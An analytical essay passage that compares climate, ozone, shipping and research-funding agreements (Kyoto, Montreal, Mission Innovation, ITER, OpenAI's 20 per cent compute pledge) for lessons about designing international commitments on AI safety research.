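Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, tested whether people would choose a game with a tipping point if they could. Each player in a group of five had 5 units and could either keep them or contribute them all to a public good. In the ordinary game, every contribution gave 2 units to each of the five players. If everyone contributed, each ended up with 10. But a player always did better by not contributing, and if nobody contributed, each had only 5.

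In the tipping game, only contributors benefited from the contributions, so a player did better by contributing if at least two others did. In one version, full contribution still paid each player 10. In the other, contributing cost an extra 2, so full contribution paid only 8 and a player needed three other contributors to gain by contributing. The extra cost represented the disadvantage of a technology standard, which is rarely the cheapest way to meet a goal.

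Each group chose a game by majority vote four times and played five rounds after each vote. Every group that chose the tipping game reached full contribution. All the groups soon moved to the tipping game when it could pay 10, but about half never did when it could pay only 8. The groups that never switched had cooperated relatively well in the ordinary game and thought they had chosen correctly, but they earned less than the groups that switched.

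The result suggests that governments should not reject a workable agreement just because a better one exists in theory. But coordination was easier in the experiment than it would be in a treaty, because a majority could commit the whole group to one game, while states can refuse to join. More importantly, players who did not contribute received nothing from those who did, whereas a safeguard in one country may protect neighbours that contribute nothing.

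### Whether AI safeguards have a tipping point

AI safeguards will behave like the one in the table only if each state's net gain from adopting rises as others adopt, and by enough to outweigh the temptation to stay out. States also need to see what the others have done, or they may not believe that the tipping point has passed.

Shared tests might meet these conditions. If five states ran different tests, a company that wanted to sell in all five would need to go through each set. If four agreed to accept one another's results, the fifth would have a good reason to use the same tests. Hardware for checking commitments might also qualify, because it is of little use to a state whose partners don't have it.

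Other safeguards could instead make staying out more rewarding as more states adopt them. If a safety measure makes AI systems slower or more expensive, companies in states that don't require it can win customers from the growing number of competitors that must comply. Blomquist and colleagues describe this kind of rivalry, in which states may hold back on safety for fear that competitors will put the same resources into military or economic advantage.

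No one has established that any AI safeguard has a tipping point, or where it would be. Barrett calls his climate model "just a first look". Negotiators would need evidence about the particular safeguard before relying on others to follow.

### Sum, best effort and weakest effort

The best form of commitment also depends on how individual efforts combine. Some public goods depend on the sum of all efforts, some on the best single effort and some on the weakest. Suppose five states put in efforts of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. If the state at the bottom raises its effort from 1 to 2, the sum rises by only a twentieth, from 20 to 21, the best effort stays at 10 and the weakest effort doubles.

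| What the result depends on | Example from safety research | Commitment that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | Searching many AI models for flaws | Aggregate target |
| Best single effort | Finding a way to prove that a system meets its specification | Joint project in a named area |
| Weakest effort | Adapting safety tests for use wherever developers build or deploy AI | Common minimum standard, with help for states that need it |

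An aggregate target suits the search for flaws because each additional team can examine something new. It matters little which state employs a team, as long as teams don't repeat one another's work. Blomquist and colleagues also class the development of shared assessment standards as work suited to an aggregate target. That fit seems weaker, because five competing standards may be less useful than a single shared one.

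A breakthrough usually requires concentrated effort. If a project needs $50 million and five states each spend $10 million in separate laboratories, all five may meet a spending target without any finishing the project. A sectoral agreement could pool the money, and it would not need every country to join. ITER, the fusion project, for example, has seven partners: the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States.

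Concentrating research on one project can be a mistake when nobody knows which method will work. Suppose each of five methods has an independent 20 per cent chance of success. Trying all five raises the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If each state can make a serious attempt, an agreement should encourage states to try different methods.

A spending share is worst suited to problems where the outcome depends on the country that does the least. Blomquist and colleagues compare AI safety to disease control, where poor monitoring in one country can endanger all the others. Under Agreement A, a state with an AI research budget of $5 million would owe $500,000, which might not pay for a competent testing team. Other states could exceed their targets by billions without filling that gap. A common standard would show the gap directly, although a poor state might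 need money and training to meet it.

### Objections to separate agreements

Separate agreements can leave gaps. The Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *A Sectoral Approach as an Option for a Post-Kyoto Framework*, which summarises a 2008 proposal by Akihiro Sawa, supports sectoral targets but admits that they would not cut emissions in every sector. Barrett replies that Kyoto had gaps too, and that negotiators can cover the missing sectors in separate agreements. This reply is weaker for safety research, because negotiators can't list every area of it in advance, as they can with the industries that emit carbon dioxide.

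A standard can also trap its users in a poor technology, because the effects that help it spread make it harder to replace. In the example, suppose all five states use the cheaper safeguard and each gains 2 a year. Then a better safeguard is invented, worth 3 a year to each state that adopts it. It also costs 4, minus 1 for every other state that uses it. A state that switched alone would gain 3 − 4 = −1, so each state would keep the old safeguard unless others switched too. If all five switched together, each would gain 3.

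An agreement can solve this problem by having all parties change at the same time. In response to the worry about lock-in, the Belfer Center paper cites oil tanker standards, which countries replaced through a series of agreements. But AI may change faster than tankers. A test that is useful at signing could be useless once every new model passes it, so an agreement would do better to set a procedure for updating the tests than to fix the tests themselves.

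Another objection is cost, which Barrett partly accepts. He wants links between the separate agreements so that countries do not pay far more to cut a tonne of emissions in one sector than in another. Some sectors also depend on one another. Electric cars, for example, reduce emissions much more if power stations are clean.

The gap between research and use also affects which research states are willing to fund. Barrett compares nuclear fusion with capturing carbon dioxide from power stations. Even countries that care little about the climate have reasons to fund fusion research, because it could give them electricity. Carbon capture makes electricity more expensive, so research on it is useful only if countries later agree to use it. The Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *Barrett Proposal*, another version of his plan, therefore pairs an agreement on research with one on technology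 standards.

A company may fund AI safety research on reliability because customers will pay for a more reliable product. Technology that lets states check one another's AI commitments is closer to carbon capture, because it has little value until those commitments exist. A promise to fund this technology would be more convincing alongside a promise to use it.

Separate agreements require more negotiations, and a small state may not have enough experts to attend separate talks on evaluations, incidents and verification. Sawa acknowledges that the proposal faces high transaction costs, difficulty in collecting industry data and possible conflicts with competition law. AI companies could face the same legal problem if they had to exchange information about unreleased products.

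Barrett can answer that not all of these talks need to include every country, particularly talks on research, and that a failure in one need not stop the others. But states also lose some bargaining power when they negotiate each subject separately. In a single negotiation, a state might accept a burdensome duty to report incidents in return for access to another state's testing laboratory. Under separate agreements, it can take the access and refuse the duty unless negotiators make one a condition of the other.

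## What happened when climate and ozone treaties used each form?

Barrett bases his case for separate agreements on two treaties as well as on theory. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited each industrialised country's total greenhouse gas emissions, while the Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted one family of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Montreal was far more successful, even at reducing greenhouse gases, but it is harder to tell how much of its success came from its narrower scope.

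### Kyoto's national limits

Dividing a total among countries does not guarantee that they will meet it. After the Toronto conference of 1988, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to cut its emissions by 20 per cent, the cut the conference had proposed for the world. According to Barrett, none of them met its pledge. The Kyoto Protocol's limits, which were legally binding for 2008 to 2012, averaged about 5 per cent below the 1990 level. The table shows how four countries stood in 2005, in percentages of their emissions in the base year, usually 1990.

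| Country | Kyoto limit | Emissions in 2005 | Gap | Gap if forests and land use count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | −6 | +25.3 | 31.3 above | 60.2 above |
| Japan | −6 | +6.9 | 12.9 above | 13.1 above |
| Australia | +8 | +25.6 | 17.6 above | 3.5 below |
| Russia | 0 | −28.7 | 28.7 below | 27.7 below |

Russia's emissions had fallen because its economy had changed, so it had a large surplus of emission allowances to sell. A country that bought them could comply without anyone cutting emissions. Australia was within its limit only if its forests and land use counted. A spending target for safety research could have both problems if some states already met it when they signed and others counted borderline projects.

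Kyoto's 30 per cent penalty for missing an emissions limit carried over into the next period, when a country could cancel it by negotiating a looser limit. The penalty was also not legally binding. Article 18 of the protocol required an amendment to make it binding, and the parties had not adopted one by 2008. An amendment would have taken effect only after three-quarters of the parties ratified it, and would have bound only those that did. Even then, a country could have missed its next limit too and carried the penalty forward again.

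The parties could also bar an offender from emissions trading, but this would have hurt some countries that had complied. Barring a large seller would have raised the price of permits for every buyer, and barring a large buyer would have lowered the price for every seller.

The Kyoto Protocol's penalties mattered little, as Canada's record shows. The government that ratified the protocol forecast that Canada would exceed its emissions limit by 45 per cent in 2010, and the next government abandoned the limit. Canada withdrew in December 2012, just before the first commitment period ended, and faced no penalty.

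### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

A country that missed its limit might have emitted even more without the treaty. To estimate the difference, *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) examined 40 countries that produced more than 80 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide. It compared average emissions in 1997–2000, before most countries ratified Kyoto, with those in 2004–07. Emissions per person grew by 20 per cent in countries without Kyoto limits and by 4 per cent in countries with them.

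The treaty may not have caused all of that gap, because countries that already expected their emissions to fall had more reason to accept a limit. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore looked for factors that would predict whether a country accepted a limit but would not themselves affect emissions. They used earlier population growth and membership of the International Criminal Court, which they took as a sign of a country's general willingness to join treaties. With this correction, and allowing for factors such as economic growth, they estimated that Kyoto had reduced domestic emissions by about 7 per cent.

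*Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012) calculated each country's carbon footprint, meaning the emissions from making everything its residents use, wherever the factories are. If a German steelworks closes and Germans buy Chinese steel instead, Germany's domestic emissions fall but its footprint may not. Kyoto did not reduce footprints. Countries with limits imported more carbon in the form of goods, and their net carbon imports rose by about 14 percentage points relative to their domestic emissions (an earlier version of the paper estimated about 17). The paper concluded that Kyoto had "at best no effect on world-wide emissions".

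The estimate uses data that end in 2007, a year before the limits took effect, so it captures how countries prepared for Kyoto, not how they behaved under it. When the economists left out the formerly communist countries, they could no longer detect any fall in domestic emissions. The sample of 40 countries is also too small to rule out a modest effect on footprints in either direction.

Even if the estimate is right, it is only partly evidence against aggregate targets. Aichele and Felbermayr blame the treaty's incomplete coverage. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and developing countries had no limits. A sectoral treaty on steel with the same gaps could also have moved steelmaking abroad.

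Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries share a goal for global temperature, but each writes its own pledge, which can be a national total, a target for one industry or a mixture. Paris therefore has neither the negotiated national limits of Kyoto nor the shared obligations of a sectoral treaty. It also has no penalty for missing a pledge. In Project Syndicate, economists including Barrett describe the voluntary commitments made at UN climate conferences as "mostly hollow".

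### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. If the treaty had limited only production, a party could have closed its factories and imported the chemicals, and if it had limited only consumption, the factories could have kept running to supply non-parties.

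The treaty also bans parties from trading the chemicals, or products that contain them, with non-parties. Negotiators had intended to ban trade in products made using the chemicals as well, but experts found this was not feasible. According to Barrett, the parties never had to impose the trade ban, because the threat was enough.

Unlike Kyoto, Montreal covers developing countries. They had easier limits at first but had to reach the same end point as rich countries. From 1990, a Multilateral Fund also compensated them for the costs of complying. Rich countries pay into the fund according to the scale the United Nations uses for its budget, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

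By 2021 world consumption of ozone-depleting substances had fallen to 1.35 per cent of its 1986 level, according to *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances*. But compliance was not perfect, and after 2012 atmospheric levels of one of them, CFC-11, began to fall more slowly than scientists expected. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* attributes part of the slowdown to new emissions from eastern China, probably from new production. In *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) warned that unexpected emissions of several chemicals were undermining the treaty, although they credited it with avoiding more global warming than any other treaty.

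### Comparing the two treaties' effects on the climate

Many ozone-depleting chemicals are also powerful greenhouse gases. Velders, Andersen and colleagues (2007), in *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate*, estimated that compliance with Montreal would reduce yearly emissions of these chemicals by the equivalent of about 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1990 and 2010. They put Kyoto's target at about 2 billion tonnes a year. Barrett therefore writes that Montreal had cut greenhouse gases by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to.

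That ratio uses two different baselines. The 8 billion tonnes are a fall from the 1990 level, while the 2 billion are a cut from the level forecast for 2010 without Kyoto. The 8 billion should also be reduced by about 30 per cent, because losing ozone cools the climate slightly and some of the replacement chemicals warm it. The figures from Velders and colleagues allow two comparisons that are more consistent, in billions of tonnes a year.

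| Cut measured from | Montreal, after deductions | Kyoto's target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 1990 | about 5.6 | about 0.97 | about 6 |
| Emissions expected in 2010 without the treaty | 9.7 to 12.5 | about 2 | about 5 to 6 |

Montreal's lead is therefore larger than Barrett's figure suggests. The second row is less certain because it assumes that emissions of the chemicals would have grown by 2 to 3 per cent a year and that governments would have taken no other action. Velders and colleagues themselves think that, without Montreal, negotiators would almost certainly have included most of these chemicals in Kyoto. One of the five worked for DuPont's fluorochemicals business, although they declared no conflict of interest.

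Both rows compare what Montreal largely achieved with what Kyoto only promised in its first period. But fewer emissions were left to cut under Montreal. By 2010 the chemicals' remaining emissions were equivalent to about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with roughly 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide itself. Velders and colleagues thought later rounds of Kyoto could affect the climate much more than any further action under Montreal.

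### The same gases under two treaties

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) offer a closer comparison, because both treaties have dealt with them. Companies adopted HFCs as substitutes for CFCs, and because HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, Montreal did not originally restrict them. But they are strong greenhouse gases, and Kyoto counted them in its national totals.

Kyoto also let rich countries meet their limits by buying credits for emissions cuts in developing countries. Most of the early cuts involved HFCs, including one that is an unwanted by-product of making a refrigerant. The flexible system was expensive in this case. Barrett cites an estimate by Michael Wara that countries could have eliminated these HFC emissions for less than €100 million, €4.6 billion less than the credits cost. Manufacturers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, which gave them a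 reason to make more refrigerant.

In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to reduce HFCs directly, through the Kigali Amendment. The amendment has its own trade measure, and rich countries help poorer ones with the cost. It won strong bipartisan support in the Senate of the United States, which never ratified Kyoto, as the economists in Project Syndicate point out. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* reports that HFCs would have added 0.28–0.44 °C to global warming by 2100 without the amendment, compared with about 0.04 °C under it.

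These projections assume that countries will comply. In his 2022 slides, Barrett put a question mark next to Kigali in a list of possible successes. The political agreement is already a success, but its timing helped. Chemical companies had begun to announce less harmful alternatives by 2007. A separate agreement on HFCs might have been much harder to reach in 1997, when Kyoto was negotiated.

### A sectoral agreement that stalled

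Shipping seems well suited to a sectoral agreement. It has its own UN agency, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), and countries already enforce pollution rules by refusing port access to ships that don't meet them. In 2023 the IMO's members set a goal of net-zero emissions by about 2050. They then drafted a Net-Zero Framework for ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 per cent of the sector's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

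The framework would limit a ship's emissions per unit of energy used and tighten the limit over time. Ships would pay $100 a tonne for missing the stricter of two targets and $380 a tonne for emissions beyond the more lenient one, according to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*. Cleaner ships could sell their surplus, and a fund would reward low-emission ships and help developing countries.

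In April 2025 countries approved the draft 63 to 16, with 24 abstentions. Before the vote on final adoption that October, the United States threatened countries that supported it with tariffs, port taxes, sanctions and visa restrictions. Some developing countries feared that the charges would raise food prices. Members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025).

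The next round of talks ended on 4 December 2026, again without adoption. Rhein-Zeitung's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026) reports that negotiations will continue in April and October 2027. Any carbon price for shipping will now start in 2029 at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal* (2026).

Barrett's 2022 slides list shipping as a candidate for a switch of technology, so the delay counts somewhat against his approach, although he proposed a change of fuel and not this mix of standards and charges. The delay also shows that concentration in an industry can make regulation easier to block as well as easier to achieve. Countries that together hold more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn an IMO vote by objecting in writing. Panama and Liberia, where many owners register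 their ships, were among the opponents in 2026. Broad talks did no better that year. The UN climate conference in Turkey had ended without a joint declaration about two weeks earlier.

### How much did the form matter?

Kyoto and Montreal differ in at least five ways, and only the first is directly about the choice between aggregate and sectoral commitments.

| | Kyoto | Montreal |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the limits | National totals of several gases | Production and consumption of particular chemicals |
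| Countries with limits | Industrialised | All, with easier initial limits for developing countries |
| Duration | Five years | Permanent |
| Help for developing countries | Payments for individual projects | A fund that covers the cost of complying |
| Pressure on non-parties | None | A trade ban |

Negotiators could have given an aggregate treaty like Kyoto permanent limits, wider membership and a larger fund. The trade ban is harder to separate from Montreal's sectoral form, because it applied to goods that customs officers could identify. If the sectoral form made the difference, it probably did so mainly through the ban.

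The two problems also differed. A few companies made CFCs, and Barrett concedes that they were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market when it closed the old one. Ozone loss harmed every country, largely through deaths from skin cancer, and substitutes were fairly cheap. But gradual climate change helps some countries, and preventing it costs more relative to the benefits. Barrett calls the starting conditions for the ozone treaty "unusually favourable". For some countries, the benefits of protecting the ozone layer may even have been large enough to justify acting alone.

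Barrett replies that the treaty still "made a huge difference" and that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. Production figures in Velders and colleagues support him. After scientists warned about CFCs in 1974, consumers and several governments turned against their use in spray cans, and yearly world production fell from about 910,000 tonnes to 850,000 by 1979. But other uses kept growing, and production reached 1.17 million tonnes by 1987, the year of the treaty. Favourable conditions had not been enough without an agreement, though this does not show that the agreement had to be sectoral.

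There are too few treaties to settle the question statistically. Aichele and Felbermayr could compare countries that accepted Kyoto limits with countries that did not, but no comparable group of treaties differs only in form. Negotiators may also choose narrow treaties for problems that already look solvable, which would make the sectoral form appear more effective than it is. The different outcomes of Kigali and the shipping framework suggest that a sectoral treaty still needs affordable alternatives, and that powerful states must consent to it or at least tolerate it.

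### What safety research shares with ozone

AI safety research has some of the advantages of the ozone case. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models, so an agreement among a few parties could affect much of the industry. These companies also employ many of the people who could do the research, as CFC makers had the chemists to develop substitutes. However, as in shipping, an agreement with few essential parties can fail if one of them refuses.

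The Montreal Protocol is also a precedent for the regular updates that AI tests would need. Its parties had adjusted or amended it seven times by 1998 as the science and the available substitutes improved.

The largest difference between ozone protection and AI safety is that governments could tell chemical companies to replace CFCs with other substances. Many AI safety problems have no known equivalent of a substitute, and the research is meant to find one. States also disagree about how serious AI risks are, so some may see little national benefit in paying for the research. A trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's also wouldn't work for most research.

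The Montreal Protocol also had an independent check. Scientists noticed unexpected CFC-11 emissions by measuring the atmosphere, without access to any factory. A research agreement would have no comparable measurement to reveal that a government had quietly abandoned a promised programme.

The Multilateral Fund would be easier to copy. Rich states could contribute in proportion to their United Nations payments to fund testing teams in countries that cannot afford them. This would be most useful for safety work that depends on the weakest participant, and the fund could release the money in stages as each team began to deliver results.

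## What happened when states and companies promised research effort?

Governments have sometimes promised research itself, and these promises are a closer guide to Agreement A than Kyoto is. The largest recent one is Mission Innovation, which governments launched at the Paris climate conference in November 2015. Its members, later 23 countries and the European Union, said they would "seek to double" their public spending on clean energy research, development and demonstration over five years. According to Mission Innovation's account of its first phase, they also promised to publish their figures every year. None of the commitments in that account carries a penalty.

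### What the members counted

Each member decided for itself which spending to double. The country reports in Mission Innovation (2019) show how much the starting points differed.

| Member | Yearly baseline | What the member counted or left out |
|---|---|---|
| France | €440 million | Left out nuclear research, about €500 million |
| Germany | €450 million | Left out institutional funding, but added some programmes that began after the launch |
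| United Kingdom | £200 million | Left out basic research |
| Australia | A$107 million | Left out demonstration projects |
| Austria | €16 million | Counted only flagship projects |
| China | 25 billion yuan | Included coal research |

These choices were not necessarily dishonest. France, for example, may not have wanted to double its nuclear research. But doubling a narrow baseline takes little new money. Austria raised its figure by 90 per cent in the first year it reported, to €30 million, by adding €14 million. By comparison, its entire public spending on clean energy research in 2015 was about $196 million in 2022 prices, according to *Mission Innovation, Phase 2* (2023), an evaluation by the American think tank ITIF.

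A broad baseline causes a different problem. China's reported spending rose from 25 billion to 42 billion yuan by the third year, and coal made up 45 per cent of the increase. China listed the coal work under "cleaner fossil fuels", a label that could cover both capturing carbon dioxide and burning coal a little more efficiently. Excluding coal, China's spending rose by 59 per cent instead of 68 per cent.

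Members had this freedom even though the International Energy Agency (IEA) had long sorted energy research into standard categories. Safety research has no such categories, so parties to Agreement A would have even more freedom to choose a convenient definition.

### Did spending double?

By its own count, Mission Innovation came fairly close to its target. Mission Innovation (2021) reported that 18 members had raised their combined yearly spending from $8.1 billion to $13 billion over four years, a 60 per cent increase. China accounted for almost 40 per cent of the extra money.

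ITIF used the figures governments send to the IEA and reached a much less favourable result. Among the 19 members with data, only the United Kingdom doubled its spending between 2015 and 2020, and six cut theirs. ITIF's headline increase of 16 per cent is an average of the countries' percentage changes, so Chile's $13 million counts as much as the United States' $6.9 billion. The dollar totals in ITIF's table rise by 27 per cent. Climate Policy Lab's *The Important Outcomes of Mission Innovation* puts the increase at almost 40 per cent.

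Mission Innovation names six countries among those that doubled their relevant spending. ITIF's table confirms only one of them.

| Country that doubled its spending, according to Mission Innovation | Change from 2015 to 2020, according to ITIF |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +113% |
| Canada | +56% |
| Netherlands | +54% |
| Japan | +15% |
| Norway | −1% |
| Chile | −52% |

Both columns could be accurate, because a government can double funding for the programmes in its baseline while cutting others. It can even do this by moving money from those other programmes into the baseline ones, which produces no additional research. ITIF also adjusts for inflation. The two counts differed early on: ITIF (2019) noted that members reported an increase of $4.6 billion between 2015 and 2018, while the IEA counted $2.6 billion. Members needed $9 billion by 2020.

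ITIF's count omits China, India and three other members because they do not report to the IEA. One of these five claimed the largest increase of any member, so the true overall rise may have been higher than 27 per cent. But no available estimate comes near 100 per cent.

The verdict also depends on the year. Spain's spending in 2020 was 19 per cent below its 2015 level, then rose almost eightfold in 2021. France passed its target in 2022. An evaluator would count both as failures at the deadline, but might count both as successes two years later.

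Even when measured accurately, growth in a country's spending is a poor guide to how much it contributes. The United Kingdom more than doubled its spending as a share of GDP but ranked thirteenth in ITIF's table, at 0.049 per cent, while Finland cut its share by 45 per cent and still ranked third, at 0.076 per cent. Many governments spend almost nothing on AI safety research, so doubling it would cost them very little.

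### Did the pledge cause the increase?

The best evidence that the pledge made a difference comes from Meckling and colleagues (2022), in *Energy innovation funding and institutions in major economies*. They examined eight major economies from 2000 to 2018 and found that joining Mission Innovation coincided with a jump in the growth of clean energy research funding, while competition with China coincided with a more gradual rise. Government stimulus spending after the 2008 financial crisis went to fossil fuel and nuclear research.

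The timing of the jump suggests that the pledge increased spending, but Mission Innovation was launched at the conference that produced the Paris Agreement, when governments had other reasons to spend more on clean energy. The data also end two years before the deadline. In Cipher's *Global ‘coopetition’ accelerates public investment in energy innovation* (2022), the study's lead author says that smaller economies did not significantly increase their funding. If the pledge itself caused the increase, it apparently had much less effect on them. Cipher discloses that one of its backers is a partner of Mission Innovation.

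Individual budgets offer more direct evidence. In Mission Innovation's *Highlights in 2020*, Canada's government says its 2017 budget specifically cited the doubling commitment when raising spending. This is the government's own account, but it at least shows officials using the promise to argue for money.

In the United States, the Obama administration asked Congress for money to fulfil the pledge, but the Senate's energy spending bill left most of it out, according to ExchangeMonitor's *GHG Daily Monitor Vol. 1 No. 102*. Senator Dianne Feinstein said that she regretted the decision but that her committee's allocation was too small. American spending still rose by 36 per cent between 2015 and 2020, mostly under a president who withdrew the country from the Paris Agreement, so some of the increase probably had little to do with the pledge.

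Climate Policy Lab considers the initiative a success despite the missed target, citing the falling cost of clean technologies, including solar panels, between 2015 and 2020. This is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because research usually takes years to affect prices, and much of what made panels cheaper in 2020 must have begun before 2015.

The extra money may not have come from the activity that governments wanted to reduce. UC Berkeley's *New Study Examines Drivers of Government Investment in Energy Innovation* reports that nuclear power's share of public energy research fell from 42 to 24 per cent between 2001 and 2018, while fossil fuels kept their share. Most of this shift came before Mission Innovation, but it suggests that a safety research target could draw money from other useful science and leave capabilities research untouched.

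### From a spending target to missions

In June 2021 the members of Mission Innovation began a second phase without the doubling target. They organised much of their joint work around missions, including clean hydrogen, zero-emission shipping and carbon dioxide removal. Under the launch statement, each member would report on a national plan and take a "demonstrable leadership role" in at least one mission or in a platform for exchanging knowledge. A government can do both without increasing its research budget.

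The members gave only brief reasons for the change. Mission Innovation said in 2021 that the second phase would focus on "impacts and outcomes". ITIF adds that the missions replaced the Innovation Challenges, earlier joint projects that had neglected some of the industries where emissions are hardest to cut. Neither explanation mentions the missed target.

The first phase combined aggregate and sectoral commitments, so comparing the two phases is not a clean test of one against the other. Alongside the spending target, the first phase had eight Innovation Challenges on subjects such as smart grids, carbon capture and hydrogen. These mostly produced workshops, research plans and fairly small joint funding rounds. Eleven countries took part in one call for carbon capture projects, which had a budget of up to €30 million. Another call, which France launched to bring electricity to areas without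 a grid, gave nine projects €1.8 million in public support. Members reported nearly $5 billion a year in extra spending over the same period.

There is no good evidence that the missions did better. Mission Innovation's technical advisers warned that a shortage of resources was a key risk for some of them, and the hydrogen mission was still revising its goal and its measures of progress. OECD's *Conducting thorough analyses of the effectiveness of missions at a critical milestone* describes similar problems in net-zero missions generally, with objectives that often lack focus and many targets that can't be measured.

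Spending figures can't show whether the missions made a difference. Public spending rose by about 8 per cent in 2021 among the 18 countries and institutions with data for both years, but Spain accounted for almost half of the increase. Governments had also set most of their 2021 budgets before the missions began. A fair evaluation would compare what each mission delivered with what its members would have done anyway, but none appears to exist.

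ITIF proposes another spending target. It wants members to increase spending on clean energy research at least twice as fast as their economies grow until it reaches 0.1 per cent of GDP, and to exclude those that refuse or fail to report accurately. This would correct for low starting points. But if a government would lose little more than its seat at a yearly meeting, it may prefer to leave.

### The European Union's 3 per cent

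In 2002 European Union leaders agreed that spending on research and development should reach 3 per cent of GDP by 2010. The private sector was to provide two-thirds of it, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Share of technological breakdown* (2025).

The EU missed the deadline for spending 3 per cent of GDP on R&D and still falls well short. Eurostat's *EU spending on R&D exceeded €403 billion in 2024* (2025) puts the 2024 figure at 2.2 per cent, up only 0.1 percentage points in ten years. At that rate, the EU would reach 3 per cent around 2100. Spending in euros rose by 62 per cent over the decade, but nominal GDP grew almost as fast. Reaching the target in 2024 would have taken about €137 billion more.

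Shares vary widely around the EU average. Science|Business lists six countries at or above 3 per cent, from Denmark at 3.0 to Sweden at 3.6, while Romania spends 0.46 per cent. Belgium's share has grown by a percentage point since 2014. It is hard to credit the target with this growth, because countries whose shares barely moved had signed up to the same goal. It is also impossible to observe how much Europe would have spent without the target.

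Unlike Mission Innovation's members, EU governments cannot choose their own baselines. Eurostat publishes comparable figures for all of them, so nobody seriously disputes that the EU missed its target. The shortfall has been visible in these figures for years, but the EU has not corrected it.

Governments had difficulty partly because most of the money they promised was not theirs. They can offer companies tax relief or grants, but they can't decide how much a carmaker spends on its laboratory. A national target for AI safety research would have the same weakness if it included company spending.

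### ITER and the promise of a machine

ITER's members promised to build a particular machine. The reactor is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses lasting 400 seconds, according to IPPLM, a Polish plasma physics institute. No government can count an unrelated laboratory as part of ITER, so relabelling other research to meet the commitment is much harder than under a spending target.

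The project has nevertheless fallen far behind schedule. The dates in the table come from Physics World and from ITER (2024), in which the organisation explains its latest plan.

| Plan | First operation | Full fusion fuel (deuterium and tritium) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | 2016 | |
| 2011 | 2019 | |
| 2012 | 2020 | |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

The jump from 2025 to 2034 exaggerates the most recent delay. Under the 2016 plan, operation would have started with "first plasma", a brief, low-energy test of an unfinished machine. The 2024 plan drops that test and starts with 27 months of research on a more complete reactor. It reaches full magnetic energy three years later than the 2016 plan and uses the full fuel four years later.

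First plasma was the ITER fusion project's main public milestone for more than a decade. In Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*, Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, calls the milestone "really rather symbolic". He may well be right about the science, but the example shows that even a project with a physical product can abandon an awkward milestone.

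Costs have risen too. Physics World reports a 2010 estimate of about €15 billion. The 2024 plan would add €5 billion, though that figure was still under review when ITER announced it. Gizmodo, citing *Scientific American*, gives a total of more than $22 billion, four times the initial estimates. The exact cost is unknown because members contribute many of the parts directly instead of paying for them through a central budget.

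More recent figures are better. In the January 2026 slides *ITER*, Barabaschi (2026) reported a schedule index of 1.03 and a cost index of 1.15. In standard project accounting, this means the project had done 3 per cent more work than planned and 15 per cent more than expected for the money spent. These are the organisation's own figures, and they seem to refer to the 2024 plan, which already allowed for the earlier delays.

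ITER is more clearly additional research than most of the spending under Mission Innovation. Its members might have funded other fusion experiments without it, but they are very unlikely to have built seven machines of this size. However, if the 2024 plan holds, the full-fuel experiments will begin 33 years after the members established the organisation by treaty in 2006. An AI safety project that took this long would probably be studying systems that were no longer in use.

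### OpenAI's 20 per cent

The best-known promise of effort in AI safety came from a company, OpenAI. In July 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. It said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured "to date" to this work over four years. Many later reports left out "to date" and described the promise as 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power.

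The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups, as Goldman (2024) reported, citing Bloomberg. A few days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited unnamed people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received what OpenAI promised. According to Quartz's summary of the report, OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz.

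Tech Brew later reported that a *New Yorker* investigation had put the team's actual share of computing power at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the magazine that the company would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", but gave no figure for computing power.

OpenAI promised a fixed amount of computing power, so the team's share could fall as the company grew without breaking the promise. But for a fifth of the original stock to shrink to 1 or 2 per cent of the total, OpenAI's computing power would have had to grow ten- to twentyfold in ten months. OpenAI might also argue that it planned to deliver most of the computing power in later years, or that safety work by other teams counts towards the promise. Outsiders can't test either of these last two explanations without published accounts.

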